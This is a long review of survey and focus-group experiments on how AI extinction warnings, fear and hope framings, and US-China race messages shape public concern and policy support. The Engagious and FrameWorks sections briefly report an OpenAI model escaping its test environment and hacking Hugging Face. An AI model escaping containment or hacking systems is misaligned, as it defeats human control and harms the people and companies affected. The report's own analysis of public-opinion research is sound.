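The better reason to discount the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment is that it did not recur in the third, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. The two results differ by more than chance would readily explain, so differences between the experiments may have mattered. Half the people in the second experiment were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type instead of all of them. Rating a whole list may have reminded people how many present harms there are. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about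 0.15 points (interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.05), so a small distraction effect on perceived impact remains possible.

### How small an effect could the experiments have missed?

In the third experiment, the intervals on the ten-point scales exclude falls in concern of more than 0.11 to 0.18 points, depending on the question. The average would fall by 0.18 points if 18 in 100 readers lowered their rating by one point and the rest did not change theirs. A much larger fall is unlikely, at least in people who have just read five headlines.

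The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. Even before any adjustment for multiple tests, it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall on these scales only if the true fall was at least about 0.4 points. The 10,800 participants were split across three experiments with four groups in each, so each comparison used only a fraction of them. The intervals are still wider than expected for groups of 1,200 people. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, groups of that size would give a margin of error of about 0.16 points. The margins here are 0.25 to 0.29 points, perhaps because only some of the participants answered each question.

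Ratings of present harms went up in the first experiment and down in the second, so they can't have been stuck at the top of the scale. If people had already been giving the highest rating, the scale would mainly have hidden a rise in concern, and the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. It could have hidden some falls too, because a person who would have answered 12 if the scale allowed it could become less concerned and still answer 10.

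Separate ratings measure concern, but they may not reveal competition for attention. A person could rate their concern about bias 8 out of 10 both before and after reading about extinction, yet spend that evening watching videos about rogue AI. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes and rate the importance of other societal issues, though they base their conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings. Their data are public, so other researchers can check whether the rankings agree with the ratings. Researchers could measure attention directly by offering people several articles after the headlines and recording which ones they open.

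### Five headlines and months of news

The critics worry about months of coverage, but a survey shows people only five headlines in one sitting. Repetition could turn a tiny distraction from present harms into a large one, or people could get used to the warnings and ignore them.

The experiment also differs from real news coverage because it gave people headlines about extinction without taking any others away. A newspaper has limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about discrimination, and readers would then lose information that keeps them concerned about discrimination. Researchers can imitate this replacement by comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about present harms, instead of with the group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi's design allows this comparison.

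By February 2024, the control group had already lived through most of a year of news about the extinction statement and similar warnings. If that coverage had reduced the public's concern about present harms, it would have reduced the control group's too, and the experiment would have measured only the effect of five more headlines. Warnings have since become much more prominent, as the reach of Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 shows.

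Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears about alarmist coverage "may be exaggerated". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That seems about right, though even for individuals the evidence concerns only large and immediate effects.

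### People who put other problems first

Some people reject extinction warnings because they care more about something else. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyzes the comments of the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities mattered more, while 23% said AI would not cause extinction and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Some gave more than one reason.

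The comments that Rethink Priorities quotes under this heading resemble the distraction argument, but they are mostly about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and hardly any mention harms that AI causes now. One person wrote that climate change would make humans extinct "way way sooner" than AI could. *Nature*'s editors wanted less talk of extinction so that people would pay more attention to AI's other harms, while many of these respondents wanted less attention to AI altogether. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response on fast.ai to the statement, makes a similar objection, citing the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change and asking whether extinction from AI is equally pressing.

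The statement's wording probably prompted many of the comments, because it ranks AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. A person who finds that comparison absurd may still want strict rules for AI. If the statement had been worded differently, the same people might have given different reasons or agreed with it.

The 36% is a share of those who disagreed, or about 123 people, which is 11% of all participants. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the US population. Among those who disagreed, younger people mentioned other priorities more often than older people did (43% versus 28%), but Rethink Priorities found this difference in an exploratory analysis and wants to see it confirmed in a larger sample. People may also have reacted to the statement for some other reason and rationalized their reaction afterward.

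The people in the 36% were still thinking about climate change and war after reading a warning about extinction. But these results don't measure whether the warning reduced their concern about other issues, because everyone read the same statement and there was no control group. Any such effect would be most likely among people who agreed with the statement, and Rethink Priorities did not formally analyze their comments.

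### Does calling it a distraction work?

Critics have said since at least 2023 that extinction warnings are a distraction, a claim that is itself meant to change minds. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how hearing this claim affects people. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about present harms don't test it, because an article about biased software can raise concern without suggesting that extinction warnings are a trick. Rethink Priorities proposed testing arguments that answer the "other priorities" objection, but that would measure the effect of the rebuttal rather than the accusation.

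The accusation that extinction warnings distract from present harms could do what critics hope and make people more concerned about discrimination and less impressed by company heads who warn of extinction. It could also make people suspicious of everyone who warns about AI, including researchers who study bias. Or it could remind people of extinction and make them more worried about it. If it lowered concern about extinction without raising concern about present harms, it would reduce overall worry about AI, which the critics presumably don't want.

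A test would need four groups. One would read an extinction-risk appeal, one the accusation that such appeals are a distraction, one both, and one neither. Everyone would then rate their concern about extinction and present harms separately, and say how much they trusted scientists and AI companies and which laws they supported. The group that read both matters most, because outside a survey few people hear the accusation without first hearing the warning.

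## Do frightening messages lead people to act or to turn away?

A person can believe a warning about AI and do nothing about it, or find it so unpleasant that they stop listening. Two psychological theories predict that frightening messages will often fail in this way, one because the messages offer no remedy and the other because they remind people of death. Researchers developed both long before anyone campaigned about AI, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

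### Fear without a remedy

According to the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people who hear a frightening message first consider how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can do something try to reduce the danger, while those who think they can't try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

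A smoker who hears about lung cancer can quit, but someone who reads that AI could kill everyone can do nothing comparable alone. The model therefore predicts that many people will turn away from a warning about extinction that offers no remedy, and that adding a believable one, such as a law, would make the warning more effective.

Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers with about 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with milder messages or none. They worked better when they told people what to do about the danger, as Witte's model predicts. But they had some effect even without that advice, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

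In 2013, Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a conclusion closer to Witte's, using a much stricter selection. They included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy independently and measured behavior. Only six qualified, and in those a greater threat changed behavior only when people also thought they could respond effectively. Together, the two reviews make it likely that a remedy helps, but they give little support to the idea that fear without a remedy drives people away.

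### Reminders of death

Terror management theory proposes that knowing we will die creates anxiety, which people manage by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about another unpleasant subject, such as dental pain. Everyone then judges one essay that praises their country and one that criticizes it. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favor the praising essay more strongly than the others do.

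Trippenbach and colleagues rely on this theory when they predict that most people will dismiss extinction-risk appeals. Their prediction goes beyond what the typical experiment measures, which is how people defend their values, and those values might agree with the message. A person who already distrusts technology companies could respond to a reminder of death by distrusting them more.

Evidence for the theory is mixed. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a fairly large average effect. But in a project called Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with 2,220 participants and could not reproduce the result, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had recruited too few people, and that the effect appeared once those were excluded. Even if they are right, an effect this hard to reproduce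 in a laboratory is a poor basis for predicting how the public will react to a post about AI.

### An experiment on fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. The fear article dealt only with the risks. The hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from the risks to those efforts.

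The researchers asked readers what emotions they had felt while reading, both to check that the fear article frightened people and to separate the effect of emotion from other differences between the articles.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived level of existential risk from AI | Fear article raised it most, then mixed, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than control after all three, with no significant difference among them |
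| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read about the risks or discuss them | Slightly higher than control after the fear and hope articles |

On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear article gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If each group had 300 people, that is about 27 people versus 6, and the margin of error on the difference of 7 percentage points is about 3.6 points. The fear article also cut the share who gave the lowest rating to a third of the control group's. If many readers had reacted by denying the danger, that share should have gone up.

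People found the fear article less credible, which limited its effect on perceived risk. The hope article produced the highest average support for a federal agency, and Roniger attributes at least part of this small lead to its readers finding it more believable and expecting regulation to work better. That fits Witte's model. But the lead over the other two articles was not significant, and people who felt more fear supported regulation more, so the experiment doesn't show that hope is the better way to build support.

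Readers of the fear article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI's risks and start a conversation about them in the next six months. They did so even though the article offered no remedy, which should have made avoidance easiest to see. The effects were small, and people don't have to act on an intention they state in a survey. The survey may also have supplied the missing remedy by asking about a regulatory agency and a pause.

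The evidence on the effects of emotion is weaker than the evidence on the effects of the articles, because Roniger could randomly assign the articles but not how frightened each reader felt. People who were already worried about AI would probably feel more fear while reading and also want more regulation, even if the fear itself had no effect on their views.

The hope article also gave readers information that the fear article did not, so its effects can't all be attributed to tone. In comments on the research, Roniger agrees that the articles differed in ways other than tone and describes some of the findings as exploratory. Roniger also says the dissertation tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

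### Doom and emergency in climate messages

Climate researchers have run much larger experiments on gloomy messages, and some have measured what people do as well as what they say. A 2024 study by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues compared 11 interventions with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The intervention that used the consequences of climate change to produce negative emotions increased sharing of climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other. Beliefs and support for policies were harder to change, and no intervention raised either by as much as 3%.

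Participants could also have real trees planted by completing a tedious number task. None of the interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it, even though the doom message increased sharing. Roniger's questions about reading and talking are closer to sharing than to the tree task, so the increase in those intentions is no reason to expect that the same readers would spend an evening at a meeting.

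The word "emergency" seems to matter very little. Goldwert and colleagues tested ten terms, including "climate change", "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", on 6,132 people in 63 countries, and the choice of term made no detectable difference to how willing people were to act. Changing a single term is a far weaker treatment than having people read an article. It resembles the single "Pandora's box" sentence about AI, which also had no clear effect.

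A message can also be urgent in what it asks people to do. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomized trial with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, that reached over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The advertisements promoted local climate events, some with an urgent instruction and others with a polite request, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). The paper recommends telling people to act rather than asking them. But that comparison tested how to word a request, not whether the advertisements should have made climate change sound more frightening.

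### Which AI messages do people find most compelling?

The argument against leading with extinction relies heavily on a MaxDiff test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran for the Seismic Foundation in October 2025. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

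The 1,063 people in the sample each saw 15 questions with four of the 18 messages per question, so every message appeared an average of about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times in total.

The simplest way to score a message in a MaxDiff test is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,540 times and was chosen as most compelling 1,100 times and least compelling 700 times would score (1,100 − 700)/3,540, or about +0.11. People choose one of each in every question, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero.

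The jobs theme had the highest average score, followed by the children theme, whose three messages scored most consistently. The weapons messages did moderately well. People were more likely to choose the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

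Without a control group, a message's low rank is not evidence that it backfired. In a hypothetical example, 20% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 25% after reading a message about extinction, and 35% after reading one about jobs. The extinction message would rank last in a MaxDiff test of the two, even though it raised signing by five percentage points. It would also rank last if it had lowered signing to 15%.

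A campaigner who can place only one advertisement may find the ranking more useful than the effect of each message. But the ranking depends on people knowing what would move them, and the same paper gives a reason to doubt that they do. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

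### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people don't engage with extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Extinction's last place in the ranking is consistent with all three reasons, but also with a simpler one, that people thought the messages were untrue. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these three mechanisms operate in the case of AI.

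Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own findings don't fit well with the idea that death is what puts people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they ranked above messages about existential risk. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, and the researchers think such cases are what make the public pay attention. They also found that messages about jobs and children worked best when they stressed the risk. So fear didn't seem to put people off, at least when the danger was familiar.

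An experiment could test whether the fear of death leads people to reject frightening messages about AI. One group would get a message in which AI kills everyone, and another would get a message in which AI permanently takes control but everyone lives. If the first group rejected its message more often, and people found the two scenarios equally believable, the fear of death would be a plausible cause.

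### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, sought funding to test AI messages in experiments in Britain and the United States. Its proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included eight groups in each experiment. The lab's March 2026 trial was randomized and preregistered and had 3,467 British participants. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who recently became interested in AI safety, gives some of the results.

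The lab measured people's willingness to act after they read about AI harms. On an index of up to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are better evidence than a ranking by the audience because they are based on how willing people were to act.

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index so that the best message would get 100. If so, the extinction message's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The score also doesn't show that the message backfired, because the essay doesn't compare it with a group that read nothing.

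Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, and Battiston and colleagues have also used a petition in an AI experiment. But the essay gives only the total, so it is unclear whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the others.

The essay finds the same pattern outside surveys. About 300 people attended the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than traveling to London for a march. The town's residents also had a specific project they could stop, and did, so the difference may have more to do with having a remedy than with extinction.

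### Executives' warnings and a real incident

If people reject extinction messages because they don't believe them, better evidence should help. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes something like this disbelief. Engagious ran focus groups with dials for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants heard a script in favor of AI safety rules. It began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

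The July script used warnings from three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to argue for taking catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

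The August script was presumably more frightening than the July one, since it described something that had happened, and it was also more persuasive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject warnings to protect themselves from fear. It fits Roniger's finding that the fear article lost some of its effect because people found it less credible. Conservatives may also have distrusted these executives in particular, in which case a warning from someone else might have worked in July.

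But Engagious did not run a controlled comparison. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed skeptics, and a claim that AI is dehumanizing in place of one that AI makes people dumber. News about AI continued between the two rounds. An experiment could isolate the effect of the incident by randomly assigning people to a script with either the executives' warnings or the incident and keeping the rest of the script the same.

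Focus group participants also hear one another's reactions, so their answers aren't independent. If one person says the incident is horrifying, the next may agree out of politeness. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or any scores from the dials, so readers can't check its description of the effect as sizable.

Engagious doesn't name a sponsor either. The sponsor presumably wanted a script that would win support for regulation, because Engagious rewrote the pro-safety script between rounds and tested a "techno-optimistic" script as the opposition. Such a client has good reason to want an honest answer about which script works. But a consultant has a commercial reason to report that it found an effective script, and the memo calls the winning script "compelling" and its opponent's arguments weak.

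In a July study, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked specific measures better than the general idea of more regulation. If support is already high without fear, a catastrophic warning can add little to it, though it could still affect how much people care or whether they contact a politician.

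### Does calming people down help?

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on communication, recommends the opposite approach. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI could one day "take over" seemed reassured by this and began to talk about AI as something humans control. FrameWorks thinks people can concentrate on present harms, such as biased policing, once their existential fears have receded. As in Witte's model, FrameWorks expects people to engage more when they feel able to do something.

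The FrameWorks Institute also ran three randomized survey experiments, each with a control group that read no message. According to its methods supplement, it surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023 and tested 32 messages. The messages defined AI, explained bias, or appealed to values such as justice. None warned of extinction, and FrameWorks did not ask people how much they feared an AI takeover.

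The claim that the definition eases such fears therefore rests on six focus groups with 36 people in total, and on two rounds of 50 interviews. A separate pilot survey of 250 people compared five definitions and found that people understood AI better after reading one, but it had no comparison group of people who read no definition.

The experiments show that some explanations change what people understand. Two messages about human involvement in AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2% compared with the control group. But FrameWorks made at least 160 comparisons, testing 32 messages against a control group on five or more sets of questions. About eight of them would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone, and FrameWorks mentions no correction for this in the supplement. It also asked about support for policies, but all the graphs it published to back up its recommendations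 are about understanding.

The reassurance that AI lacks awareness is also flawed, because an AI system doesn't have to be conscious to escape from a test environment or help someone build a weapon. The interviews and focus groups took place between December 2022 and August 2024. Someone who heard the same definition after an AI model had hacked another company might find it less comforting.

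## Do messages about a race with China make people want faster AI development?

A race frame implies that the United States should go faster because China might win, whereas a bare warning of extinction includes no remedy. But "faster" could mean spending more on military AI, loosening safety rules at home, or restricting China's technology. Someone who fears China may want a bigger military budget and a ban on Chinese chatbots but still want American companies to test their models before release.

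A large American experiment from 2018 covers military spending, and a small pilot study covers restricting technology. No published experiment seems to have tested how reading a race message affects people's answers to questions about safety rules.

### The arms-race experiment

The experiment on military spending appears in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a longer report. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) give its full wording and results in *Artificial Intelligence*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults from 6 to 14 June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe preregistered their analysis. All respondents read the introduction about an AI arms race between the United States and China.

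The control group read nothing more, and each of the other groups also read one of the three articles:

- The stay-ahead article called for heavy investment and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's program to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- The war-risk article warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they don't fully understand or control, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk calling national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
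- The common-humanity article repeated that warning word for word but replaced Musk with Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, with proper management, a force for good.

Respondents then rated the two statements in random order, one supporting more military AI despite the arms race and the other supporting cooperation with China despite the harm to American advantages. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The averages in the table come from the published weighted answers and exclude the 12% to 16% of respondents who answered "don't know".

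| Article | People | Agreed with military investment | Average, military investment | Average, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead | 505 | 48% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The difference between any two averages in the same column has a margin of error of about 0.16 points, or slightly more after weighting. Only the war-risk article had a clear effect relative to the control group, and only on military investment, where it lowered the average by 0.19 points. It had no clear effect on support for cooperation.

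Readers of the stay-ahead article supported military investment slightly less than the control group did, contrary to what the article's argument would suggest. That difference could easily be chance, but the result makes a rise of more than about 0.1 points unlikely. Support for cooperation fell by 0.11 points, but this estimate is less informative because the true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly 0.3 points to a small rise.

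One reason may be that the article told people little they didn't already believe. Just before the experiment, respondents rated either the United States' or China's AI research against that of other industrialized countries. About 46% of those asked about the United States rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 53% of those asked about China. People who already think China is at least as good won't learn much from a warning that it is catching up.

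### What does "27%" mean?

The war-risk article lowered the share of people who agreed with military investment by 3 percentage points, from 49% to 46%, and raised the share who disagreed by 6 points, from 14% to 20%. Zhang and Dafoe write that the article decreased agreement "by 27%", which a reader could easily mistake for a drop of 27 percentage points.

The 27% appears to be a relative fall in the average score. Excluding people who answered "don't know", the average fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or 31%. But Zhang and Dafoe's analyses of other questions include all 2,000 respondents, so they must have given the "don't know" respondents some score. If each of them gets the overall average, the control group scores 0.61 and the war-risk group 0.45, a fall of 27%.

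This percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The effect is clearer when described as 0.17 to 0.19 points on a five-point scale, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. In their executive summary, Zhang and Dafoe write that information about the risks "slightly decreases" support.

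### How solid is the war-risk result?

The paragraph about uncontrollable weapons and nuclear escalation may not explain the lower support for military investment. It also appeared in the common-humanity article, whose readers supported military investment as much as the control group did.

The quotations might explain the difference. Musk blamed competition between countries, an idea people accept if they agree with the statement about military investment, while Hawking spoke of AI's dangers in general and ended on a hopeful note. If so, the effect would come from one sentence by one famous person. The difference could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons with the control group. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. The war-risk result has a P value of roughly 0.02, which would not pass a strict correction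 for six tests. Zhang and Dafoe made such corrections elsewhere in the survey but mention none here. Across the two warnings combined, support for military investment fell by about 0.10 points, with a margin of 0.13.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a later survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, covered six military uses of AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who thought AI was riskier tended to support these uses more. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that warnings increase support. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous also want their own side to have it.

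### Wanting both

Support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who wanted one were about as likely as anyone else to want the other. Most of the public did not treat the two policies as opposites, the way campaigners on both sides tend to.

The chapter also says that 29% of those who favored cooperation favored investment, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation so close to zero. About half of all respondents agreed with investment, so about half of cooperation's supporters should have agreed with it too. The chapter may have described the 29% wrongly, since it is close to the expected share of everyone with an opinion who would agree with both statements.

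Zhang and Dafoe think the war-risk article made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The correlation was −0.12 among its readers and −0.06 in the control group, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. But with a little over 400 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. More usefully, Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing opinion pieces or videos that explain how American investment in military AI makes cooperation with China less likely, since their articles didn't explain that trade-off.

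### Everyone had already heard about the race

Because the control group also read the introduction, the experiment can't measure the effect of hearing that there is a race. That effect could be large. Suppose that 40% of people who had read nothing about a race would support more military investment, that the introduction raises this to 49%, and that the stay-ahead article adds nothing. Zhang and Dafoe would then have measured an effect of zero, even though talk of a race had increased support by 9 points. The introduction could also have frightened people and lowered support.

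An earlier part of the questionnaire adds to the problem. Zhang and Dafoe had each person rate some of 13 challenges in governing AI. For 766 of the 2,000 respondents, these included a US-China arms race, described in almost the same words as the warning in the war-risk and common-humanity articles. If people answered the questions in the order listed, more than a third of the control group had already read that warning. If the warning affects people only the first time they read it, the experiment would detect only about 62% of its effect.

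The policy statements also frame AI as a race. People had to say whether the United States should invest more "to make sure it doesn't fall behind China's" capabilities, so even a group that skipped the introduction would have seen the race framing. A cleaner experiment would give the control group a text of similar length on another subject, then ask everyone about military AI, safety testing and the pace of development without mentioning China.

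Even that would measure only the effect of one more mention of the race. In 2018 many respondents were probably reading about an AI race for the first time. Since then ChatGPT has appeared and the US government has opened its AI strategy with winning the race, so most Americans who take a survey now have already heard of it.

### Restricting a rival's technology

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 randomly assign a message about China or foreign rivalry and then measure support for AI rules, faster development or international cooperation. Some come close but measure other outcomes. For example, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* (2025) tests real warnings about China but focuses on party unity and foreign policy in general.

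The closest work on restrictions is *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a pilot survey of 199 Americans that political scientists Yujin Zhang and Gary Ziwen Zu presented as a conference poster in 2025. Each respondent read about a technology that was becoming popular with consumers and said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The descriptions randomly varied whether the technology was advanced or average and whether a domestic or foreign owner controlled it. The foreign country could be friendly or competing, and democratic or not.

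Zhang and Zu expected a trade-off between efficiency and security. An advanced foreign technology does more for the economy, but relying on it may be more dangerous, especially if it comes from a competitor. In the pilot, higher scores meant more encouragement:

| Owner of the technology | Average technology | Advanced technology |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Friendly country | 3.2 | 2.9 |
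| Competing country | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The results fit the theory, but 199 people are too few to establish most of it. Foreign ownership lowered the score by 0.58 points, with a margin of error of about 0.43. The gap between friendly and competing countries was 0.30 points, with a margin of error of 0.33, so rivalry itself may have made no difference. The poster's regression table gives the effect for friendly countries the opposite sign from these averages, probably because of a labeling error.

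Zhang and Zu planned a study of 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, but the full results do not appear to be public. Even the full study would show only whether people want to restrict technology from a rival, not whether hearing about the rival makes them want their own country to develop AI faster.

### Building more data centers

Support for data centers is closer to support for faster AI development, because companies can't train or run large AI models without them. Heering and Voeten ran an experiment in Germany (*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support for Data Centers*) in which some people first read about digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own digital infrastructure. Reading about it increased support for building more data centers only marginally.

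Heering and Voeten also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judge proposals whose features vary at random. Participants strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the operator's nationality had a large effect even compared with a substantial rise in electricity prices.

Germans cared who owned a data center, but a reminder of why ownership matters hardly made them want more data centers. Arguments about foreign dependence may change which companies people accept more than how much they want built. Germans also objected to operators from the United States, a military ally, so hostility to a rival doesn't fully explain the preference. Foreign ownership also mattered more clearly than rivalry in Zhang and Zu's pilot.

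The Rainey Center concluded from a US voter poll that the security case for data centers, including competition with China, "still matters" but that local concerns such as electricity bills are gaining ground. In the same poll, 61% of voters wanted Congress to write into law technology companies' pledge to generate their own power. Like the German result, this gives little reason to think a race message would make people accept data centers they otherwise oppose, though a poll can't measure the message's effect.

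### Looser safety rules

American politicians invoke the race most directly to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper argues that this narrative limits what US regulators attempt and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

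That could be true even if the argument persuades almost none of the public. Legislators may find it convincing, or it may give them a respectable reason to vote the way companies want. In either case, weak rules would not show that voters had accepted the argument, and voters' support for rules would not show that it had failed in Congress.

The results on military spending can't replace an experiment on safety rules. Readers could support the extra investment proposed in the stay-ahead article without giving up any protection, whereas Cruz asks people to give something up. However, a race message might increase support for some rules, such as security requirements that make it harder for China to steal an AI model.

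People also start from broad support for regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in seven countries, even the less popular ways of regulating AI received average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The experiment varied the design of the rules, not what people heard about foreign competition, so it doesn't test whether a race message could overcome that support. Polls such as Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* ask people directly to weigh AI safety against keeping up with China, but they don't test the effect of hearing about a race either.

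### Could fear of conflict favor cooperation?

The prospect of war might make an agreement with China look more attractive, though politicians usually invoke the race as a reason to go faster. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a 42-person pilot that tested how a scenario of national conflict driven by AI affects expectations. The average estimated chance that the two countries would ever jointly pause AI development was 19% with the scenario and 13% without it. The estimates for moving most AI research into a jointly monitored international project were 20% and 13%.

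With so few people, differences of 6 or 7 points are weak evidence. They also concern what people expect, not what they want. A person might expect a frightening crisis to push Washington and Beijing into a deal and still oppose the deal. In Zhang and Dafoe's much larger experiment, which did ask what people wanted, the warning of a third world war raised support for cooperation by only 0.06 points, well within the margin of error.

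## What do people choose when safety rules might cost the lead to China?

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, in questions that include the argument that safety rules could let China take the lead. Most people choose safety after hearing this argument, but these polls don't measure how it affects their choice.

### Polls that pose the choice

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Swartz works for the firm and mentions no outside sponsor, but does not say how large the majority was and only paraphrases the question.

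An earlier Change Research poll, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, surveyed 2,299 voters from 23 to 28 March 2025. Of these voters, 62% wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increased the risk from AI. Swartz calls the two polls a consistent pattern, but their questions mentioned different downsides, so they can't show whether opinion changed over the year.

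Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations".

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, had asked 1,040 Americans a similar question in June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". But the careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone whose main worry was China could choose it without giving anything up.

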